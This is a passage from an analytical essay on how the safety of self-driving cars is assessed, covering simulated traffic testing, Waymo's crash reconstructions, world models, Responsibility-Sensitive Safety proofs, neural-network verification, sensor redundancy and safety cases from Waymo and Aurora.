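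The second part puts the car in full traffic and estimates a crash rate by importance sampling. Each simulated human driver occasionally overlooks a nearby vehicle for a while, and the team adjusts how often this happens until the simulated crashes match real statistics. The simulated humans crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the team tuned the simulation to crash statistics. It also doesn't show how people would behave around an automated car.

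At each moment, the method identifies the vehicle most useful to turn into a threat by multiplying the probability that a human would make a given move by the probability that the move would cause a crash. Liu and colleagues estimate the second probability for a human-like driver, not for the system under test. Situations that are difficult only for the software may therefore get no extra sampling, and testers would encounter them only at the slow rate at which they occur naturally.

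Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The team had bypassed Autoware's perception software and given it the exact position of every vehicle. It would probably do worse with real sensors, which make mistakes.

The simulation would have to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 for Autoware to be as safe as a human driver, so this is strong evidence that limited capability holds it back. The same simulation would be much less useful for a car whose estimated rate was slightly below the human one, because an error of a factor of two could mean that the car was actually less safe than a human driver. Simulated testing can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a car is unsafe than that it is safe.

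The full-traffic test also found faults that nobody had listed. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular relative position, Autoware replanned its path and then froze. Its developers fixed the bug after the team reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

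The team tried part of the driving test on a real Tesla running supervised Full Self-Driving software, using a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases. With so few cases, its failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and the researchers claim only to have shown that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help.

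### Waymo's reconstructed crashes and chosen conflicts

Testers can also take situations from real crashes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reviewed the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They reconstructed 72 of them from police records and ran 91 simulations, each with Waymo's software in place of one driver.

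In 52 of these, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) attributes this to ordinary competent driving, such as keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights. In the other 39, the software replaced the driver who had to respond, avoiding 82 per cent of the crashes and making another 10 per cent less severe. In the remaining 8 per cent, another vehicle hit its car from behind, as in the original crash.

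These results are good evidence that the software would not repeat the mistakes that kill people in Chandler. They can't be used to estimate its death rate, because the sample contains only situations in which human drivers failed. Over the same ten years, people drove safely through many more situations that left no police record. Software that avoids all 72 crashes could still have a fault that makes it crash in some of those situations, and it could cause more crashes than it prevents.

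*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes over 13,000 scenarios that Waymo ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In each, another road user does something surprising and the car must respond. Nearly half involve pedestrians or cyclists. Many come from test-track recordings, and engineers can change the speeds and positions in them to make the conflict more urgent.

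The software had to do at least as well as Waymo's attentive-driver model on both collisions and serious injuries in each of 35 groups of scenarios, and it passed in all of them. Because each group was judged separately, good results with cars could not make up for bad ones with pedestrians. But Kusano and colleagues did not assign the scenarios real-world frequencies, and they deliberately favoured those hard enough to separate good responses from poor ones. The tests therefore can't give a regulator a crash rate or a demonstrated bound on one.

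### How well simulation matches the road

Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 of the scenarios on a track with the same software. It requires the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the track does, so that any error overstates the risk. The car might hit something, so the company can run these track tests only with soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. The check therefore doesn't cover high-speed crashes between vehicles.

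Waymo's simulated crash reconstructions can also be compared, more roughly, with its later road record. They suggested that the software would avoid nearly all crashes at junctions but could do little to avoid being hit from behind. On the road, Waymo's injury crashes have been much further below the human benchmark at junctions than in rear-end collisions. The simulations showed the same pattern years earlier, but they covered fatal crashes in one suburb, while the road record covers injury crashes in five cities.

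*Sim2Val* (2025) describes a closer comparison, in which each simulation starts with two seconds of a recorded drive and then lets the software drive for eight more. The simulated drives correlated highly with the real ones on how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and how close it came to other road users. A correlation of 0.9, for example, would let a tester with unlimited simulation reach the same precision with about a fifth as many real tests (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). But to use this method for crashes, a tester would have to know how well simulated crashes correlate with real ones, and a careful company has very few real crashes to compare.

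Newer simulators generate the scene with a *world model*, a neural network that takes a scene and an action by the car and generates what the sensors would record next. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates both camera and lidar data. Its examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. This makes it much easier to test situations that no fleet has recorded. The announcement doesn't include figures on how closely the generated scenes match real ones, and it is hard to see how Waymo could check this for situations it has no recordings of.

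Generated driving scenes can look realistic even when the events in them are not. World models learn mostly from ordinary driving, which contains few emergency swerves, so they have little data for predicting what follows one. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared two driving world models and found that the one that produced better-looking video followed the car's actions less accurately. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that models with convincing textures often broke the laws of physics, while those with stable geometry tended to get behaviour wrong.

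Oefinger and colleagues propose that a world model should count as evidence only after it passes several checks. It must respond to the car's actions, and its makers must declare the conditions in which it is valid and have it reject others. They must also be able to tell its errors from the car's, and show that success in the generated world predicts success in the real one. These demands seem sensible, but there is no reliable way to meet some of them yet. Developers can still use an unvalidated world model to look for faults, because engineers can examine each fault it turns up, but it is much harder to justify counting the car's successes in it as proof of safety.

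### Situations nobody listed

All of these methods can test only situations that someone has thought of or a simulation has generated. How much this matters depends on whether surprises on the road fall into a few fairly common types or a huge number of very rare ones, a pattern known as a heavy tail.

In each of two hypothetical cities, a car meets something surprising once every 10,000 miles. The first city has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once in a million miles, while the second has 100,000 types, each occurring once in a billion miles. A fleet drives 10 million miles in each city and meets about 1,000 surprises, and its engineers fix the software for every type they have seen. They have seen practically every type in the first city but only about 1 per cent of those in the second, where the car will keep meeting new ones almost as often as before. In both cities, the car could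 still pass every simulated test built from the types the engineers have seen.

The engineers can tell which city they are in by counting the types of surprise that have turned up exactly once. Dividing that count by the total number of surprises gives roughly the chance that the next one will be of a new type. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. In the first city, almost no type has turned up only once, so the chance is close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of types seen only once, so the chance is about 99 per cent.

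Real roads are presumably somewhere in between. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 surprises occurred only once. Then about 12 per cent of future surprises will be new, or 12 per million miles. If one in 50 of these leads to an injury crash, unlisted situations add 0.24 injury crashes per million miles to the simulation's estimate. If one in 10 does, they add 1.2, which alone exceeds an accepted rate of 1.

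The Good–Turing count gives only the first of those numbers, how often new situations will arise. It doesn't measure how dangerous they will be, and the rarest ones may be worse than average. The count also depends on how finely the engineers sort situations into types. If they treat a dog in the road at dusk and one at noon as different types, they will have more types that appear only once, so they should settle the categories before they start counting. The estimate applies only to the roads and seasons in which the fleet drove.

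A company can collect this evidence with a safety driver on board, because the count mostly concerns what other road users do. Waymo did something similar before its San Francisco launch, when it reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed a collision. Kusano and colleagues report that 106 of them, or 25 per cent, matched nothing in the scenario library. Nearly half of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways.

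That checks the library directly instead of using a Good–Turing count, but it addresses the same problem. Waymo added the missing scenarios. Checking a second batch of events against the enlarged library would show whether the figure had fallen from 25 per cent, and a regulator could reasonably ask for that result before any launch. Even a very low figure would not show how the car behaves when something new happens. For that, an assessor would need a guarantee that holds in untested situations, which mathematical proofs about planning rules try to provide.

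## What can and cannot be proved mathematically

A mathematical proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including ones nobody has listed or tested. To prove that a self-driving car is safe, an engineer would need a precise definition of safe behaviour, a model of the road and the people on it, and a model of the car, including what its sensors detect. The engineer would then have to prove from those models that the software actually installed in the car meets the definition.

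Engineers have a good mathematical statement of what to prove about collisions, but not about the rest of traffic law. Their models of other road users rest on assumptions that some people will break. They can model a car's brakes well but not its learned perception, and they have completed proofs only for small pieces of software.

### A definition of safe driving

The best-known statement of what can be proved is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They accept that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash. A car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway cannot escape if one of them swerves into it.

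RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Under its five rules, the car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way when somebody else fails to give it. It must also take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn these rules into formulas. For two cars travelling in the same direction, they calculate the smallest safe gap from a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone expects it to. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes at no less than a minimum rate. The gap must be at least:

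gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

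Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour). The rear car accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes, reaches 21.5 metres per second, and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be about 43 metres, or a little over two seconds of driving.

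The proof that this gap is enough works by induction. Two cars must get too close before they can touch, so they cannot collide while the gap is safe. When the gap shrinks to the limit, the rear car must respond as the rule requires, and the formula guarantees that it will then either stop in time or regain a safe gap. The same reasoning then applies again. The proof doesn't depend on how many miles the car has driven or why the front car braked.

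Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement, oncoming traffic, junctions and pedestrians. The car can work out its response to each road user separately and then obey the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic. If everyone on the road followed the rules and the assumptions held, nobody would collide.

RSS leaves out most of traffic law. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) rewrites the RSS rules in a formal logic of obligations and permissions, but treats general traffic laws as outside its scope. A car could drive past a school bus with its stop sign extended, as a Waymo car did, and still satisfy the formulas if it kept its distance from everyone nearby.

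### Assumptions about other people

The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If it has unusually good tyres and brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A rear car that had accelerated as hard as the rule allows, and then braked at the minimum rate, would hit it at about 6 metres per second (14 miles per hour). If the front car instead ran into a stationary lorry and stopped almost at once, the rear car would hit it at about 14 metres per second (32 miles per hour). The rear car could avoid the first crash and soften the second by braking harder than the minimum, but the proof does not guarantee either outcome.

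A designer could assume that the front car might brake harder, but the car behind would then have to keep a longer gap. With no limit on the front car's braking, the formula gives the same gap as for a stationary car, which is 68 metres instead of 43. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that driving this defensively would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to choose reasonable values. A regulator who did so would be deciding how much risk to accept, but would express it as a braking rate instead of a crash rate.

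The rear car's braking depends on the road surface. On ice it may not reach 4 m/s², so the designers need different values for ice, and the software needs to detect when to use them.

RSS's assumptions about pedestrians are more debatable. Pedestrians have priority on a residential street. In one example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person standing in the road would move no more than 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around the person. Cars have priority on a road where people normally keep to the pavement. If someone waiting at a red light steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS for hitting them.

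A fleet that followed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) perfectly could in principle never be at fault and still kill more pedestrians than human drivers do. Many human drivers slow down when a child on the pavement looks restless, even if they have the right of way. Deaths in which the car was not at fault would still count in the fleet's crash record, so a proof that the cars would never be at fault can't replace a comparison of crash rates.

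### What a proof about a neural network covers

RSS calculates with whatever positions and speeds the perception software supplies. Suppose the software does not detect the front car until one second after it starts to brake. A rear car that keeps to a steady 20 metres per second until it responds, and then brakes at 4 m/s², will hit the front car at about 10 metres per second, even though it started with the full 43-metre gap. If the software never detects the front car, RSS cannot calculate a gap.

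Some researchers try to prove that the learned components themselves behave correctly. They give a *neural-network verification* tool a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The tool tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find an input that violates it. The most successful tools calculate upper and lower limits on the values inside the network, layer by layer, and split the problem into smaller ones when those limits are too loose to settle the question.

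*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such tools. The winner settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the ones that most resembled modern perception software were tiny. An object detector worked on images of 52 by 52 pixels. Two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had at most 76,000 parameters each and classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

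For the transformers, the tools had to show that the classification stayed the same when each colour value in a 32-by-32 image changed by at most one step on a scale of 255. That set contains up to 3 to the power of 3,072 images, too many to test, but a person would see no difference between them. The set does not include images of the same pedestrian in another coat or a metre further left. Another benchmark allowed the camera to move, but by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

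A regulator would want proof that the network detects every pedestrian. Stating this in terms of pixels would require a mathematical definition of which possible images contain a pedestrian. A correct definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network. More powerful verification tools won't solve this problem, because nobody can write down the statement the tools would have to prove.

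Verification is much more useful when the inputs have a physical meaning. One of the competition's oldest benchmarks consists of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid each other. The networks have only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can state a condition for a whole range of encounters.

Another benchmark is meant to do the same for cameras by adding a second network that generates an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance. A tool can then prove that the first network's estimate stays close to the chosen distance over a small range of distances. The proof covers changes in distance rather than changes in pixels, but only for vehicles as the second network draws them.

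### Sensors that fail together

Because nobody can prove that one perception system detects everything, designers often use several. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the usual argument that if two independent channels each fail with probability p, both fail at once with probability p². For example, if each channel misses a dangerous object once in 10,000 hours, and we treat each hour as a separate trial, both miss one in the same hour once in 100 million hours, or about 3 billion miles at 30 miles per hour.

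But if 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both, such as dense fog, these shared failures alone happen once in a million hours, 100 times the rate in the first calculation. Making each channel ten times as reliable would make coincidental double failures 100 times rarer, but shared failures only ten times rarer if they remained 1 per cent of each channel's failures.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on a version of this argument with three subsystems and a majority vote. Their target is one safety-critical sensing mistake in a billion hours. They assume that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as they would if their failures were independent, for some constant c. If c is small, each subsystem can fail about once in 100,000 hours, and roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to test it.

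However, the constant c can be very large even if the subsystems share few failures. For subsystems that fail once in 100,000 hours and share 1 per cent of their failures, c is about 1,000. To meet the target, they would have to share fewer than one failure in 10,000. Confirming this from data alone would require observing more than 10,000 failures of one subsystem, which would take over a billion hours of driving, the amount the method was supposed to avoid. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection in 1993 to the use of several versions of a program in aircraft.

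The alternative is to argue from physics that the sensors fail for different reasons. Radar works well in bad weather but can misread metal objects, while cameras handle metal objects well but work poorly in bad weather. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss real objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a system with one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar, each of which builds a full model of the surroundings.

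Koopman praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly, but an article on MacSurfer quotes him as finding it "hard to believe" that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as the company assumed. Training data may be a bigger cause of shared failures than the sensors. If both channels contain networks trained on recordings of the same streets, both may miss the same unusual pedestrian, such as someone crouching to tie a shoelace.

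BMW used redundancy in a much narrower operating domain. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. In one simplified example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours of driving. To keep severe injuries from this situation below one per billion hours, the system must fail to avoid the vehicle no more than once in 2 million encounters.

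Testing the whole system to that standard would take about 2 million successful trials. With three independent channels, any two of which can trigger the brakes, the system could meet the standard even if each channel failed about once in 2,450 encounters. Engineers could test each channel to that rate on a track.

Werling and colleagues then look for causes that the channels share. They run track experiments to measure how rain, speed and the angle of the other vehicle affect each sensor, and put the results into a statistical model of the whole system. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which the sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so treating these effects as unrelated could understate the risk. This approach seems sensible for a traffic jam, where engineers can probably list most of the important causes. On an ordinary city street the list would be much longer,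 and the model would leave out any cause that nobody had thought of.

### Guarantees based on recorded data

A more modest aim is to guarantee that perception is accurate with a stated probability, and one way to do this is *conformal prediction*. Suppose a network estimates how far away pedestrians are, and engineers have recordings of 999 pedestrians whose true distances they know. They rank the network's 999 errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th, which is, say, 1.4 metres. The error for the next pedestrian will be at most 1.4 metres with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

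This method works for a network of any size and requires no knowledge of its internal workings. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) discuss it as a way to measure confidence in learned components. One team in the 2025 verification competition used it because it handles large networks better than exact methods do, though Kaulen and colleagues note that it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

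All such guarantees assume that future data will resemble past data. In the example, the next pedestrian must be as if drawn at random from the same population as the 999. If the recordings come from Phoenix and the car is now on a snowy street in Oslo, the 99 per cent figure no longer applies. Many frames of the same pedestrian also can't count as separate examples, because they are too alike.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average, like any overall failure rate, so performance can be much worse at night or in heavy rain. Engineers would also need recordings of about a million pedestrians to guarantee a limit that the network exceeds for only one in a million.

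Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar assumption when they define accurate sensing for a comfortable ride. They measure accuracy on recordings of human drivers, although a self-driving car will move differently and encounter different scenes. They expect the difference to be minor and propose to correct for it by altering the recorded data. The difference may well be minor for a cautious car on the same roads, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics, so they would have to check it by experiment.

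### From the model to the installed software

A correct proof about a driving rule does not rule out mistakes in the code that implements it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) closes this gap for one part of RSS, the rule for following another car. It models the rule in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It proves that the cars do not collide, then converts the model into running code through steps that preserve the proof. It also produces monitors that check whether simulated cars move as the model assumes.

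This small piece of software therefore has a complete derivation, which covers movement along a lane and takes the positions of the cars as given. Doing the same for a large learned planner would be far harder, and the proof might also have to cover the computer that runs it. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a condition on one machine but not on another, because the two machines rounded numbers differently.

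### Monitors that can override the planner

*Savvy* (2024) describes the *Simplex* design, which is one way to build the simple, verifiable safety subsystem that Zhao and colleagues suggest. A complex controller drives the car, and a simpler, more trustworthy one takes over if safety is threatened. Engineers then have to verify only the simple controller and the logic that switches between the two.

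The switching logic is difficult to design because safety conflicts with performance. Switching late may leave the simple controller without enough room to stop, while switching early makes the car brake in many situations that the complex controller would have handled.

*SafetyNet* (2021) measured this trade-off in simulation. It added a fallback layer to a learned planner to reject paths that would leave the road, hit something or require an impossible manoeuvre. Collisions fell by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent, but overly passive driving increased by 29.5 per cent. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested several designs with deliberate faults in the main software. A monitor based on RSS could not keep the car going when an object remained in front of it, and its interventions required braking at 8 m/s². The 43-metre example assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than this,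 so a driver following more closely might hit it.

The proof that a monitor will keep the car from causing a crash assumes that the monitor has correct information about the car's surroundings. If the monitor gets its list of objects from the planner's perception software, it will miss any cyclist that software misses. BMW's system therefore calculates safety limits separately from each sensor channel and switches to a fallback path if the car violates two or more of these limits. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) goes further and adds a second perception path with no learned components. The second path's simpler algorithms should be easier to verify, though they are unlikely to anticipate what people will do.

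### One network from camera to steering

All of these methods need access to intermediate outputs or separate components of the driving system. RSS needs the positions and speeds of other road users, the redundancy calculation needs separate channels with their own failure rates, and many monitors need a planned path to check. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may supply none of these. In BMW's example, the company would then need 2 million successful trials of the whole system instead of a few thousand for each channel.

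Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) argues for keeping sensing, planning and acting in separate models, though the company has a commercial interest in that design. An end-to-end network lacks these separate steps, but developers can recover some of them by training it to output a list of objects as well, as many already do. The list is useful for a proof only if the steering depends on it, since a network could list a cyclist correctly and still steer as if the road were empty. Models that follow spoken or written instructions also need a definition of which instructions the car should refuse. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides draft safety-case templates for such models.

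The other option is to leave the end-to-end network as it is and add an independent monitor with its own perception. Any guarantee would then come from the monitor, regardless of how the main network worked. In effect, the company would have to build a second, modular system to check the first. The two systems would also need different sensors, because if both relied on cameras, low sun could blind them at the same time.

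## Assembling the evidence into a safety case

Crash records, simulations and proofs each leave out something a regulator needs to know. A company has no driverless crash record before it launches, its simulations cover only the situations included in them, and its proofs assume that the car has correct information about its surroundings. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo conclude that no method can cover all the risk on its own, so a company has to combine several.

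A safety case is a written argument that starts from one broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe to carry passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel", and divides it into narrower claims until test results or other evidence can support each one directly.

### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

Bloomfield and colleagues list the few kinds of step that real safety cases use. An engineer can make a vague claim precise, split it into parts, calculate it from other figures, or replace a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, as when tests of a prototype support a conclusion about the production car. Each step needs its own justification. If the engineer splits "the car is safe" into one claim about day and another about night, the justification has to show that the two claims also cover dusk.

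The engineers also write down reasons to doubt their claims, called *defeaters*. Some are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a test in which the car failed to stop. Others only weaken the support for it. If the test track turns out to be better lit than the streets, the car may still be safe at night, but the track results are no longer good evidence that it is. The engineers have to answer each doubt with more evidence or narrow the claim.

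### One branch: yielding to pedestrians at night

Suppose that an invented company wants to launch on streets with a 30-mile-per-hour limit, and one of its claims is that the car yields to pedestrians at night. To make this precise, the engineers work out how early the car must detect someone. At 30 miles per hour, it travels 6.7 metres during a half-second response and another 15 metres while braking at 6 m/s², so it needs about 22 metres. The branch might then look like this:

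| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects any pedestrian in its path at least 22 metres away | Night recordings, track tests with dummies | A dummy may be easier to detect than a person |
| It recognises when someone is about to cross | Replays of recorded crossings | People may behave differently in the launch city |
| It gives way to every pedestrian it has detected | Simulation | The simulation may lack some situations |
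| It can stop within 15 metres once it brakes, even after a single fault | Fault analysis, brake tests | Wet leaves or worn tyres |
| Nothing else can prevent it from yielding | Hazard analysis | The analysts may have missed a cause |

The weakest part of the safety case is probably the detection of people who aren't upright. The *Driverless Safety Report 2025* from Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, explains that crouching pedestrians are rarer and harder to see than standing ones, and that those lying down are even more so. Aurora had never observed some of these cases on public roads, so it recreates them on test tracks.

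Suppose the invented company has driven 5 million miles at night with safety drivers and has never met a person lying in the lane. By the rule of 3, such encounters happen at most 0.6 times per million miles. On the track, the car stopped for a dummy in all 60 trials, so by the same rule it would miss at most about 5 per cent of them. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most 0.03 injuries per million miles. Each bound has 95 per cent confidence, so the product has at least 90 per cent. Human drivers injure pedestrians in about 0.34 crashes per million miles by Waymo's benchmark, so the car looks much safer.

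But the calculation treats the dummy as equivalent to a person. If the car misses half of the people in dark coats on wet asphalt, the bound rises to 0.3, so this one rare situation could account for nearly the whole human rate. Another thousand trials with the same dummy would not show whether people are harder to detect. Recording volunteers lying in front of a parked car and comparing the sensor data with the dummy's would help more.

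### What the engineering standards require

Several standards guide engineers in writing these arguments. ISO 26262, which covers faults, suits the braking claim well. Engineers list the ways a function could malfunction, rate each resulting hazard by how severe, how likely and how controllable it is, and set safety goals for the worst. The standard fits learned perception badly, because a network that fails to detect a man in a dark coat may be running exactly as its developers trained it, so it has not malfunctioned in the usual sense.

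ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. Engineers sort situations by whether they are known and whether the vehicle can handle them. In Aurora's examples, a broken-down vehicle on the shoulder is known and safe, while an icy road is known and unsafe, so the company keeps its trucks off icy roads. Nobody planned for a helicopter landing on the highway, but the truck could probably steer around it. The main danger comes from situations that nobody has thought of and the vehicle can't handle. A truck carrying a wind-turbine blade could have been such a situation if Aurora had never considered oversized loads.

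Engineers try to find and remove these unknown dangers. A neural network has no written rules to check, so they mostly have to do this by testing, and they can't tell how many failures remain.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains how a company following ISO 21448 sets a pass mark. The company chooses a benchmark, such as the human crash rate, derives from it the highest remaining risk it will accept, and converts that limit into pass-or-fail tests for the car. The 60 track trials without a miss could be one such test. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends setting limits both for the vehicle's overall record and for particular scenarios.

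UL 4600 covers the safety case itself, setting objectives for the argument and leaving most of the methods to the company. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with ISO 26262, which many carmakers read as letting them write the argument just before launch. A team that gathers its evidence first tends to write an argument that fits whatever it has, and the paper notes that this bias has already led to severe incidents in aviation. Under UL 4600, a company can instead build the product around the argument from the start. It can use any learned component, but it has to work out for itself why that component is safe.

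The standard for machine learning does not fill this gap. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. It adds guidance on matters such as checking training data and reapproving a network after retraining. But the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements. The standard offers principles instead, so each project has to write its own argument.

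The newest of these documents is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems from design to operation on the road, and an annex applies the machine-learning guidance to them. ISO exempted every system already in operation or development when it published the document in April 2025, including those Waymo and Aurora were running. It has since marked both ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

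These standards help a company organise its argument and find gaps in it, but they don't yet specify how much evidence is enough for a learned component.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo goes through a formal review before any major software update, new service area or new type of vehicle. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains how its documents fit together. The *safety framework* contains the methods and rules for judging a release, and the safety case is meant to show that these methods work. The safety case is therefore largely an argument that Waymo's process will keep producing safe releases, and it relies on that process to catch a bad one.

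Twelve criteria guide each review. Six of them concern how the car drives:

- how well it avoids collisions that others start, compared with a benchmark such as Waymo's attentive-driver model
- its predicted collision rate at each level of severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases
- how often it blocks or delays traffic
- how well it obeys traffic law
- how it behaves around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists
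- how it handles situations likely to cause serious injury, including how often staff discover new ones

The other six cover analyzing hazards, cybersecurity, checking that the system meets its requirements, handling software bugs, managing known risks, and monitoring on the road.

For the claim about pedestrians, Waymo gathers the relevant events from all twelve criteria and looks for patterns. This should reveal whether a release is better on average but worse around pedestrians. Favarò and colleagues describe this analysis as a qualitative judgement against targets that depend on the context.

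The decision passes through three levels of staff. Each method has an owner, who reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board can approve a release with limits. It might exclude dense fog from the operating domain, update a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city where it is less sure of the car. These limits reduce the harm that a wrong prediction can do.

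Favarò and colleagues do not publish the numerical targets, arguing that the industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo also has no formula for combining the twelve results. No result automatically takes priority over the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. An outsider who saw all twelve results would still have to guess what the board would decide.

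### What Aurora has published

Aurora has published the framework of claims it uses to build its safety cases, grouped under five headings: the truck drives proficiently, fails safely, keeps improving, withstands threats such as cyberattacks, and comes from a trustworthy company. Aurora selects the claims that apply to each use. While a person sits behind the wheel, the safety case includes claims about that person's training and ability to take control. Before removing the person, Aurora has to replace those claims with others about what the truck does on its own.

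When the system passes the test for a requirement, Aurora attaches the result as evidence and "closes" the claim. If the system fails, the company's Safety Review Board can have the problem fixed, reduce the risk or accept it. A closed safety case can therefore include risks the board knowingly accepted. The board consists of Aurora's own senior leaders, and it has to see a completed safety case before any driverless launch.

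Aurora launched its driverless trucks in April 2025. *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025) reports that the company had since closed safety cases for several releases. Aurora's evidence for the launch included simulations of fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks between Dallas and Houston. In these simulations, Aurora's system prevented all 29 crashes in which it could have replaced the driver who started the crash. Like Waymo's reconstructions in Chandler, these simulations can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

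Aurora has disclosed which claims it thinks it must prove, while Waymo gives more detail on how it weighs the results. Aurora's safety report mentions a threshold for acceptable performance but doesn't give a number, and a regulator couldn't use either company's publications to check whether the evidence was strong enough.

### Cars that take instructions in language

Some newer driving models also take instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might say "overtake that van" or "back up a bit", and a single network combines the words with camera images and drives accordingly. Yu and colleagues developed RAISE, a method for writing safety cases for such models, and tried it on SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

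They began with a hazard analysis of the kind used for ISO 26262, covering nine situations such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each one, they asked what could happen if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction. They also asked what should happen when the instruction is safe, which such an analysis normally leaves out. From this they derived two templates, one arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other that it carries out safe ones. Both are necessary, since a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first template but could not pull over for a sick passenger.

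The same instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on the situation. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but could kill a child standing behind the car. Yu and colleagues therefore label instructions as safe or dangerous in context, which gives engineers many more cases to test.

The safety case for SimLingo is partial and applies only to the simulator, where other road users behave randomly. It shows how to organise the argument, but before a real launch, engineers would also need to measure how often the model obeys instructions it should refuse. If the model refused all 3,000 dangerous instructions in a test, it might still obey as many as one in 1,000, and that bound would apply only to instructions like those tested. Passengers can phrase a request in endless ways, so the engineers would have to justify treating their test phrases as equivalent to everything people might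 say.

### Who checks the argument

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to launch, and they may be inclined to believe its claims. Waymo tries to limit this by having certified safety experts write the case separately from the staff who run the methods it describes. Those staff then check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should catch honest mistakes, but it does less to counter commercial pressure because everyone involved works for Waymo.

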